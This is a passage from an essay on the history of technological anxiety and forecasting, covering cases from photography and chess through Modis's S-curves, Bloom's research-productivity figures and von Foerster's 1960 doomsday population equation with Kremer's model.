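People can also doubt their rank, meaning their position as the best at some activity, paid or unpaid. The most famous remark of this kind is probably fictitious. According to legend, the French painter Paul Delaroche exclaimed, "From today, painting is dead!" when he saw one of the first daguerreotypes, photographs made on metal plates. The photography historian Beaumont Newhall, in *Eighteen Thirty-Nine*, found the line in practically every history of photography he had read. He countered it with a letter in which Delaroche called Louis Daguerre's discovery an immense service to art. *The Hand-Book of Heliography*, a guide to the new process, carried that praise on its title page in 1840. The earliest known source for the famous line is a book by Gaston Tissandier from 1874, eighteen years after Delaroche's death. Photo Museum Ireland's *From today, painting is dead* points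 out that Delaroche went on painting until he died.

In 1839, photography raised doubts about the future of painting. On 2 February The Spectator wrote that photography "looks like superseding Art altogether", because no painter could compete with nature in accuracy or speed. A few lines later it told painters not to despair, since the new process would shorten the mechanical part of their work and leave more room for taste and invention. That December the cartoonist Théodore Maurisset published *La Daguerreotypomanie*, a caricature of a world overrun by photography that included gallows for hire to engravers. Over the next few decades, photographers took most of the trade in miniature portraits. Painters as a group did better than miniaturists, partly because accuracy came to matter less in art.

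Chess was a clearer test of rank because it has a winner. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might decline a game because it would rather talk about poetry. When IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he had once thought chess required thought and now realized it did not. Kasparov won that match but lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. *Newsweek* had advertised the rematch on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but could only play chess, so many people concluded that chess had been a poor measure of intelligence.

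The board game Go then became the test, because it has far too many possible positions for that kind of search. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had learned partly by playing against itself, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Lee had predicted that he would lose at most one game. After the third defeat he said that the loss was his, not humankind's. But after a later version of AlphaGo had beaten the best professionals online, Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, wrote that people had studied the game for thousands of years without getting close to the truth about it.

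Both games remain popular with human players, but no human has regained the top rank in either. The doubt of 1997 passed only in the sense that people stopped minding, or decided that chess mattered less than they had thought. In the 1930s and 1960s, by contrast, the feared outcome did not happen. The recurrence view groups these cases together, although only the fears of the 1930s and 1960s were false alarms.

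### The power to foresee

Doubt about foresight is the least well documented. One example is Henry Adams's worry that a teacher in 1900 could not know what to teach. Another is Alvin Toffler's best-seller *Future Shock* (1970). Toffler used the title phrase for the stress and disorientation people suffer when they go through too much change in too short a time. He divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes, some 650 of them spent in caves, and wrote that most of the goods in everyday use had appeared only in the 800th. His remedies included better forecasting, so he thought people could recover their foresight with effort.

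For evidence of harm, Toffler relied on the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who had found that people were more likely to fall ill after a cluster of major life changes. But their list included bereavement, marriage and divorce, which are just as common in slow-moving societies. Toffler gave no measurable level of change at which a society would stop coping, so later events could not prove him right or wrong. The most famous line attributed to him is that the illiterate of the twenty-first century will be those who cannot learn, unlearn and relearn. It combines a phrase of his own with a remark by the psychologist Herbert Gerjuoy, whom he quotes in the book.

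Failures of foresight are easier to document than doubts about it. Mokyr and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century economists essentially failed to foresee the new industries that would employ the children of displaced workers. Most of these economists did not worry about their ability to predict.

### Why the doubt keeps coming back

The oldest well-known explanation is that people overestimate their own importance. In a 1917 essay, "A Difficulty in the Path of Psycho-Analysis", Sigmund Freud listed three blows that science had dealt to human self-love, none of which came from a machine. Copernicus showed that the Earth was not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that people were descended from animals, and psychoanalysis showed that the conscious mind did not control even itself. Freud was explaining why people resisted his own theory, and his explanation is suspiciously convenient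 because it turns every objection into a sign of hurt pride.

Bruce Mazlish, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added a fourth blow, the machine, to Freud's three in his 1967 article "The Fourth Discontinuity", which he expanded into a book in 1993. He described Freud's blows as ending imagined gaps between people and the physical universe, between people and animals, and between the rational mind and the rest of the mind. Mazlish thought the fourth gap, between people and their machines, was just as unreal, because humans had evolved together with their tools and the same scientific concepts could explain both brains and machines. He expected people to resist this idea and eventually accept it.

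Freud and Mazlish explain why doubt about human abilities returns, but their explanation gives little reason to dismiss it. The Earth, for example, is not the centre of the universe. In their account, people get over each blow by accepting that they had overrated themselves, so the doubt was justified every time.

The philosopher Günther Anders expected people's doubt about their abilities to last. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he described "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel when the things they have made are better than they are. He got the idea in 1942, when he visited a technology exhibition in California with a companion who lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders thought his companion was ashamed of having been born instead of manufactured. Engineers can redesign a machine every year, while the human body stays much the same, so on this theory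 the shame should grow as machines improve. Anders's evidence, however, was his interpretation of one man's behaviour.

The psychologist Orben offers a theory about institutions that divides each technology panic into four stages. She names the cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll the same boulder up a hill forever.

In the first stage, a technology spreads quickly and people come to believe that it changes society and that society can do little to change it. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922, 17 million in 1932 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Newspapers, politicians and religious leaders then connect the technology with an existing social problem.

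Politicians take up the worry in the second stage, because it lets them defend children and stand up to an industry. Senator Estes Kefauver made his name partly by investigating comic books in 1954, when many people blamed them for juvenile crime. Blaming comics was also easier than dealing with other possible causes. Politicians then ask scientists for a solution, and the scientists gain funding and prestige from the work.

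In the third stage, researchers repeat earlier work. They first ask whether the technology harms children in general, and only later look at differences between children, content and circumstances. They have asked nearly the same questions about radio, comics, television, video games and social media. Orben thinks the field lacks a shared theory that would let researchers apply results from one technology to the next, and compares it to a science that does not yet have a paradigm in Kuhn's sense.

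In the last stage, research is too slow to guide policy. By the time scientists have useful results, the technology is so embedded that it is hard to change, and a newer one has captured the public's attention. According to Orben, people moved on in each of these cases without evidence having settled their concerns. An old panic can therefore look silly today even though nobody showed that it was wrong.

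Orben's examples are mostly media that children use in their free time, and her theory fits them well. It does not fit Ricardo or Kasparov, who were not worried about children. It may not fit AI either. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that the alarm about AI differs from a classic moral panic because industry leaders encourage it themselves.

### Counting alarms and collecting them

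Küsters and Schneider studied technological alarm more systematically than most histories, which collect striking examples. They searched twelve leading economics journals, from each journal's first issue, for the phrase "technological unemployment", then read and coded the 133 relevant articles. The number of articles peaks in the 1930s, declines into the 1950s, rises slightly in the 1960s and 1970s, and rises again after 2010. This pattern matches the waves of anxiety that historians have described.

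The coding also shows how vague the worry was. Of the 133 articles, 85 do not define the term. While 97 state or imply that technological unemployment is possible and only four deny it, 36 state or imply that it has happened, and eight discuss it as potentially permanent. Küsters and Schneider warn that the apparent agreement may be a misunderstanding, since economists who use the same words may mean different things.

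They also used a language model to score the tone of each sentence containing the phrase, from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The average was −0.165 in the 1930s, −0.192 in the 2000s and −0.044 in the 2020s. So economists wrote about the subject more often in the 2020s but sounded less worried than in most earlier waves. The study cannot trace these concerns before 1928, because nobody used the phrase until then. It also measures the concerns of economists, which may differ from those of the public.

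Other researchers have measured anxiety about AI alone. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes Fast and Horvitz's study of thirty years of *New York Times* coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI along with hope for benefits such as better healthcare. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) builds an index of AI anxiety from headlines in European and American newspapers. Neither compares AI with earlier technologies, so they can't show whether the present doubt is unusually strong.

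The collections of past alarms come from people with a point to make. Pessimists Archive (2020), which republishes old newspaper stories about new inventions, openly presents past fears as the best antidote to present ones. *Dream machine* (2026) describes artists' fear of AI as the latest round of a "highly predictable" cycle, and recounts how a musicians' union once attacked the synthesizer as a threat to its members' jobs. It lists the genres the instrument helped to create, from hip-hop to techno, but does not count the session players who lost work. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) goes further and states that every cognitively powerful technology has caused the same fear. Collectors usually start from the alarms, but testing that claim would require starting from a list of technologies and checking whether each one caused alarm.

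### Whether this time is different

Mokyr and colleagues, who give the most careful version of the recurrence view, distinguish three kinds of anxiety. The first is that machines will replace workers, causing unemployment and inequality at least for a time. The second is moral. In the nineteenth century people feared that factory work would dehumanize workers, and today they are more likely to fear that a lack of work will. The third is that the great age of invention is over. These worries often appear when economic growth is weak, as it was in the 1930s, which suggests that people sometimes blame technology for slumps that have other causes.

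They find that critics who raised moral objections to early factories were largely right about the conditions. Workers complained of long hours, dangerous machines and the loss of control over their own time. The problem in this period was the quality of the work more than a shortage of it.

The machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced strength and dexterity but could not reason, read or make quick decisions. Since computers may come to do these things, Mokyr and colleagues find it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different. But they also point to the record of similar predictions. In 1995, for example, the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly quoted a union leader who expected that within thirty years the world might need as little as 2% of its workforce. Those thirty years ended in 2025, and the prediction was badly wrong.

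Mokyr and colleagues conclude that permanent mass unemployment is highly unlikely, mainly because of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine is ten times as productive as a person at one task and twice as productive at another. If there aren't enough machines to do everything, it makes sense to use them for the first task and leave some of the second to people. By this argument, people will still have useful work as long as machines are scarce, but the work may not pay enough to live on. Mokyr and colleagues accept that governments may have to supplement some wages and provide more basic goods.

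Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a reply to their article, compares the future of human workers with what happened to horses. Engines replaced horses in most of their jobs even though horses could still pull carts. The reply argues that machines are now substituting for human brains for the first time, after earlier machines substituted for backs and hands. This difference matters more for human work than for how humans rank against machines, since machines have already beaten the best human players at chess and Go.

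As for the third anxiety, Mokyr and colleagues doubt that technological progress will run out within the next few decades. Past inventions create new problems to solve, such as bacteria that resist antibiotics, and competition between firms and countries keeps up the pressure to solve them. Researchers also have much better tools. Sequencing a human genome, for example, cost $3 billion the first time and about $5,000 in 2013.

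## The case that progress levels off

Mokyr and colleagues doubt that invention will run out within the next few decades. Supporters of the levelling-off view can agree, since they need to show only that progress slows, either because growth is running into a limit or because each advance takes more research than the last. The physicist Theodore Modis argues for limits by fitting S-curves to historical data. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors have measured how much research new ideas require.

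### Growth that uses up its own room

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, attributes the S-curve to competition for a limited resource. His example is rabbits in a fenced field. The population grows slowly at first because a few rabbits produce few litters, grows fastest halfway to its limit, and barely grows once the field is crowded and the rabbits compete for the remaining grass. Sales of a successful product follow the same pattern, because each buyer attracts others until most people who want one have it.

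Modis illustrates this with a quantity that has a ceiling of 100 and reaches half that in year 50. The table compares it with the exponential curve it resembles at first.

| Year | S-curve | Its growth per year | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 9.9% | 0.7 |
| 30 | 11.9 | 8.8% | 13.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 5.0% | 100 |
| 70 | 88.1 | 1.2% | 739 |
| 100 | 99.3 | 0.07% | 14,841 |

Modis uses such curves to derive a rule of thumb for how much growth is left. He argues that a process cannot seriously affect society until it has reached roughly a tenth of its ceiling. A trend that people already find dramatic should therefore grow to no more than about 14 times its present level, which is far too little for a singularity.

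His forecasts have a mixed record. In the late 1980s, when some people feared that AIDS threatened human survival, he fitted an S-curve to American deaths from the disease and predicted that they would level off at 2.3% of all deaths. Data up to 1998 matched his prediction. He did much worse with microchips. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off, and he had chosen the date of the ceiling himself instead of finding it in the data. Intel's Poulson processor of that year had about 3 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, a graphics chip from 2022, has 80 billion.

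Internet use should have suited Modis better, since a share of the population can't exceed 100%. In *The end of the internet rush* (2005), he announced that the boom years were over and set ceilings of 72% for the United States and 33% for the world outside the United States and the European Union. The American forecast looked excellent for years. FRED's *Internet users for the United States*, a table of World Bank data, shows use between about 70% and 75% from 2007 to 2015, then 86% in 2016 and 95% in 2024. The eleven-point rise in 2016 probably reflects a change in the survey as well as in behaviour. The other forecast missed by more. *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, puts use at 74% for the whole world.

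Modis had allowed for a new S-curve after a decade or two of slow growth, which makes the error more forgivable. But if a second curve can start on top of the first, the first curve's ceiling does not limit the total.

### One set of milestones, two readings

The dispute between Modis and Kurzweil is unusual because both men used the same data. To measure the pace of change since the Big Bang, Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, collected thirteen lists of great turning points, including his own, Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, an Encyclopaedia Britannica timeline and one by the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. He grouped their 302 dates into 28 milestones, the last of which was the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

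Nobody can measure how much change the printing press caused compared with the first flowering plants, so Modis inferred it from the time between milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and he assumed that all 28 were equally important. Under that assumption, a milestone followed by half as long a gap counts as twice as much change. The industrial revolution came 123 years before modern physics, which came 50 years before the cluster that includes DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, so modern physics counts as about two and a half times as much change as the industrial revolution.

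Kurzweil put the data in a graph early in *The Singularity Is Near* and read the shrinking gaps as continuing acceleration. Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve. The logistic curve fit somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential. Its midpoint fell around 1990, which would mean that change was fastest then and has been slowing since.

This result depends heavily on the last few dates. The final gap, from the DNA cluster to the internet, is 45 years, only slightly shorter than the 50-year gap before it. But those twentieth-century dates came mainly from Modis's own list. Sagan's was the only other list that covered the century, and Modis thought its calendar format distorted the dates. He also chose the margins of error for these milestones arbitrarily. When he tried his method on another author's list of 13 events, the midpoint was around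 1860. The S-curve's better fit is therefore weak evidence that change has peaked.

The curve called exponential in this contest is actually hyperbolic in calendar time. Each gap between milestones is a little less than half as long as the one before (13.4 years, then 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on), so all the gaps together add up to only about 25 years, and the curve reaches a finite-time singularity around 2026. In a later update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted that none of the milestones the curve predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. This is strong evidence against the hyperbola but much weaker evidence against Kurzweil, because his forecasts rest on exponential growth in computing and he had called an extension of his milestone chart "utterly invalid" in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*.

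In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) now counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023. His 2002 curves had put the next milestone at 2013 or 2038, so AI's arrival matched neither forecast. The last three gaps on his new list of 14 milestones are 46, 46 and 28 years. The latest gap is the shortest yet, but he still interprets the list as a curve near its peak. He expects the next milestone around 2050, when he predicts a cluster of advances in fields such as bioengineering and quantum computing, and he thinks it will add less change than AI. A milestone comparable to AI in the 2030s would be evidence against his forecast.

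A deeper problem with both readings is that people near the present chose the milestones. Suppose someone names one great event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so events seem to speed up towards today. A scholar who chose milestones the same way in 1500 would have seen events speed up towards 1500. Kevin Kelly makes a similar point on his website The Technium about charts with logarithmic scales on both axes, where the explosion always appears to be "just about now".

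Modis raised the same doubt in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was. He accepted that fading memory alone could explain the whole pattern. His method may add to the effect, because he sorted the dates into intervals that get longer further back in time. Korotayev, a scholar of long-run history who reanalysed the series, also expects a slowdown after the supposed singularity, but his result depends on the same kind of list. Change may well have accelerated over these periods, but lists of milestones are not enough to establish that.

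### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil's reply to Modis, which appears at the end of *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, does not depend on the milestones. He says that his own book makes the same point about S-curves in almost the same language, and that new methods of computing have already replaced exhausted ones several times. Engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, then turned to transistors and later to integrated circuits. He cares about calculations per second per dollar, after inflation, and finds that this measure has grown at least exponentially for more than a century. He says that the number of internet users will obviously reach a ceiling, but that it does not measure the power of the technology.

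Kurzweil also points to software. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute. Faster processors account for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. He accepts that physics will eventually limit computing, but he puts that limit trillions of times above present performance.

Modis answers that a series of S-curves eventually forms one larger S-curve. He may be right, but his own work shows how hard it is to find that larger curve's ceiling. He got a ceiling of around 9 billion when he fitted an S-curve to world population since 1900, and 1,750 billion when he used population since the time of Christ.

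In a short comment on the same chapter, Vinge asked what level of computing and software is enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. This question matters more than the shape of the curve, because even if AI progress follows an S-curve, AI could pass human ability long before the curve flattens.

### The rising cost of ideas

The levelling-off view has better evidence in economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the results of research with the effort that went into it. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as:

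research productivity = percentage growth per year / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is usually calculated by dividing research spending by the average pay of a highly educated worker, which adjusts for rising wages and differences in talent. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially forever. Many economic models assume this simple form of the idea production function.

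Computer chips are the clearest case. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 35% a year, doubling about every two years. Meanwhile, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. If research productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too. It hardly changed, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to growth. Other ways of counting the whole industry's research spending show productivity falling between 8-fold and 26-fold, and counting Intel's spending alone shows a 347-fold fall.

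| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up about 1.7-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
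| All cancers, all publications | 1975–2006 | up 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials only | 1975–2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold |

For crops, Bloom and colleagues measured results by the growth in average harvest per acre. For cancer, they estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates and divided them by the number of scientific publications. In 1985, the ratio was more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each publication of a clinical trial on cancer. By 2006, it was just over one year. For new drugs, they counted approvals, which does not measure how useful each drug was. They also looked at individual companies and found falling research productivity in more than 85% of them.

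Research productivity across the whole economy has halved about every 13 years, according to the paper, which Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation*. The United States therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews these results, in which cotton is an exception, alongside evidence from other papers.

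### What the falling figures mean

One objection is that the result depends on the unit. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises performance by a fixed percentage, and they admit that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Measured by transistors added instead of percentage growth, output per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold. Percentages are still the right unit for testing whether exponential growth can last, but the results do not show that researchers achieve less in absolute terms.

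Progress could also slow within each product while new kinds of product sustain overall growth. The economy-wide figures are meant to answer this objection, but they are less precise than the case studies. They measure results by total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, and it can change for reasons unrelated to research. The spending figures also include investment in films, music and books.

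Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number would less than double the ideas they find. Bloom and colleagues reply that research productivity would still fall if they halved the growth rate of research effort in their calculations. They suggest that productivity might have fallen so steeply in chip research partly because the field expanded rapidly, so researchers used up the easier ideas sooner.

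These objections leave most of the finding intact. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the paper, accepts that ideas get harder to find but denies that this alone implies stagnation. Growth can continue as long as research effort rises fast enough. The number of human researchers can't keep doubling forever, especially now that population growth is slowing, but that limit may not hold if AI systems can do research. For this reason, Chan and colleagues consider an intelligence explosion possible even though they accept that ideas get harder to find.

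### Slower growth since 1970

The economist Robert Gordon thinks the slowdown has already happened. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he estimates that American total factor productivity grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by only 0.64% a year from 1970 to 2014. He attributes the difference to the kinds of inventions made in each period. A house can get running water, electric light and a flush toilet only once. Travel sped up from the horse to the jet airliner and then stopped getting faster. Computers transformed communication and entertainment but changed food, housing and transport much less. According to Bloom and colleagues, Gordon regards the faster growth of 1996 to 2004 as a temporary blip.

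Critics reply that economic statistics miss the value of free digital services. Gordon answers that the statistics missed even more in the earlier period, when clean water and medicine saved millions of lives. His account of the past is persuasive, but it gives little basis for a forecast, because the fact that a house needs plumbing only once doesn't show whether someone will invent something equally important.

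In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found what looked like a similar decline in science. Their index measures whether later authors who cite a paper also cite the earlier work it built on. If six of ten later papers cite only the paper, two cite both it and its sources, and two cite only the sources, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score of 1 means that the paper has completely displaced its sources, and −1 means that every later paper that cites it also cites them. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field, although the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same.

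Part of this fall may come from faulty records. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out that a paper with no recorded references scores 1 if anyone cites it, and that databases more often lack references for older papers. They argued that these papers drive the reported decline. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains when they leave such papers out. Other critics note that reference lists have grown longer, which lowers the score even if science has not changed. These problems make the index much weaker evidence than the research costs that Bloom and colleagues measured.

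### What this view predicts for AI

If progress in AI levels off, each further gain should cost companies more, and the economy should respond more slowly than the technology improves. Fisher and Severini describe economists who expect bottlenecks, in which slow innovation in one industry holds back others that depend on it. Daron Acemoglu, one of these economists, adds that where nobody can clearly measure success, AI has to learn from what people do and will struggle to outperform them. This worry is reasonable for management, but much less convincing where a system can test its own attempts, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself.

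In the best-known version of this forecast, AI's effects on society spread slowly even if AI itself keeps improving. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products, and expect adoption to be the slowest. Factory owners needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Hospitals and other organizations where mistakes can kill also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly.

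In July 2025, Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superhuman AI much sooner, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that many professionals, including doctors, already use chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to reorganize. Slow adoption elsewhere also does little to delay AI research, because AI companies can use their own systems as soon as they work. Narayanan and Kapoor's forty-year example therefore applies better to factories and hospitals than to AI laboratories.

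Narayanan and Kapoor clarified in September 2025 that by "normal" they did not mean trivial or predictable. In a joint statement that November, they and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work. They also agreed that such a system would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They still disagree mainly about how soon that could happen.

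## Does the long record of population and output show acceleration?

A list of milestones depends on who draws it up. World population is a better measure of the long run because scholars can estimate it from censuses, tax records and archaeological remains. It is also a rough guide to technology, because for most of history better tools and crops increased the number of people rather than their incomes. Economists have also estimated world output back to ancient times, but from much less evidence. In the best-known forecast based on these records, world population becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

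### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published the forecast in the journal *Science* in November 1960. They began with a textbook model in which each individual contributes the same amount to growth each year, so the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that crowding then slows the growth of an animal population, producing an S-curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people might be different because they can communicate and cooperate, so humanity as a whole might act like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be better at producing food and avoiding danger, and would grow by a higher percentage each year.

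They wrote this as

dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

where N is the population, and a and k are constants to estimate from the data. If k is 1, doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate, and growth is hyperbolic. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and found that the best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and it doubles in about half the time left. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

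The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

To show that the date was reliable, von Foerster and his co-authors calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted it from the population evidence of their own times. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Much of this improvement comes from the shrinking distance to the date, since Charlemagne's and Elizabeth's errors were both about a quarter of the time remaining. They also measured these errors against their own forecast rather than an observed event.

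The article added that food would not be the problem, because technology had always kept up, and that our great-great-grandchildren would instead "be squeezed to death". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported the forecast with its conditions, including a cooperative world society, an unlimited food supply and no nuclear war.

### How the curve held, and how it failed

The table compares the formula with the actual population. The actual figures up to 1990 come from the economist Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which takes them mainly from United Nations yearbooks.

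| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years the forecast was, if anything, too low. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation became less accurate from around 1993. Both statements fit, because the curve overtook the real population in the mid-1990s and then rapidly pulled ahead. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula had population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. A month before doomsday it gave about two trillion people. DeGeurin (2026), in *In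 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the actual number at around 8.3 billion.

The equation had critics from the start. *Science* printed two batches of letters about it in 1961, which the systems scientist Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population*. The dispute was largely between demographers and natural scientists. Demographers forecast population from birth and death rates and expected growth to settle down. The natural scientists who defended the equation replied that growth had been speeding up, and that communication between people kept enlarging the available resources. For a long time the population totals fitted the equation. Umpleby published a note in *Science* in 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and in 1990 he described the dispute as a scientific revolution in demography, about five years before the equation stopped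 matching the totals.

Anyone who looked at growth rates could have seen the failure coming much earlier. The formula requires population to grow by about 1.6% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s. Kremer's figures show actual growth of 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8%. So the growth rate had stopped rising by the 1970s, whereas hyperbolic growth requires it to keep rising. The total stayed ahead of the curve for another twenty years only because population had started ahead and grown unusually fast in the 1960s. The accurate totals were therefore poor evidence that the equation still described population growth.

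People disagree about whether the forecast was serious. Javier Birchenall marked the anniversary in *Science* with "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, credits Birchenall with describing the model's novelty, early successes and final failure, but objects that he misses the joke. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, and says von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to assume stable growth and to persuade people to act before the planet's limits forced a change.

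The 1960 article supports Rocha. It ends by proposing a control mechanism for population, a "peoplo-stat", which it estimates would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Shendruk points out that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Cohen's criticism that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children" is fair, because the article discusses smaller families as something governments would bring about with laws and taxes. In most countries, people had fewer children without being taxed for having more.

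### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's idea of humanity as a single player did not explain how a larger population would speed up growth. Kremer supplied a mechanism, starting from the fact that an invention costs the same to make no matter how many people use it.

The argument begins with farming on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A p^α

Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is the population, and α is a number below 1. The model counts all the world's land as one unit, so land drops out of the equation. If α is two-thirds, doubling the population raises output by only about 59%, so output per person falls by about a fifth.

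Kremer then assumes, as Thomas Malthus did in 1798, that population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. A better plough makes people richer for a while, so more children survive, and the larger population then brings income back down. In the long run, better technology supports more people at the same income. With α at two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

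Next come the ideas. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and technology improves at twice the percentage rate:

growth rate of A = g × p

Here g is how productive each person is at research. Because population follows technology, its growth rate must also be proportional to p:

growth rate of p = [g / (1 − α)] × p

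This is von Foerster's hyperbola with k equal to 1. In the model, a larger population only has to contain more people who might have an idea, and the idea has to spread. Its members don't have to be cleverer or cooperate better.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the few periods with billions of people dominate the calculation. When he gave long periods more weight than short ones, the share fell to 62%. He also acknowledged that the relationship disappears in some periods, such as the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, when the Mongol conquests and then the Black Death killed many people.

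Kremer considered whether technology might have accelerated without help from a growing population. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the level of technology, this would require r to be about 4, so a doubling of technology would raise its percentage growth rate eightfold. Kremer noted that technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War without any such rise in its growth rate. He concluded that r, with population held constant, could not be above 1. This counts against a simple version of the acceleration view, in which technology speeds up just because there is more of it. In Kremer's account, past acceleration also required a growing population.

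### Five regions cut off by the sea

Population and technology rose together for thousands of years, so a correlation over time is weak evidence that one caused the other. Kremer therefore compared societies that were cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between regions. The Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. If they began with similar technology and population densities, the largest regions had the most potential inventors and should have advanced fastest.

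| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 |

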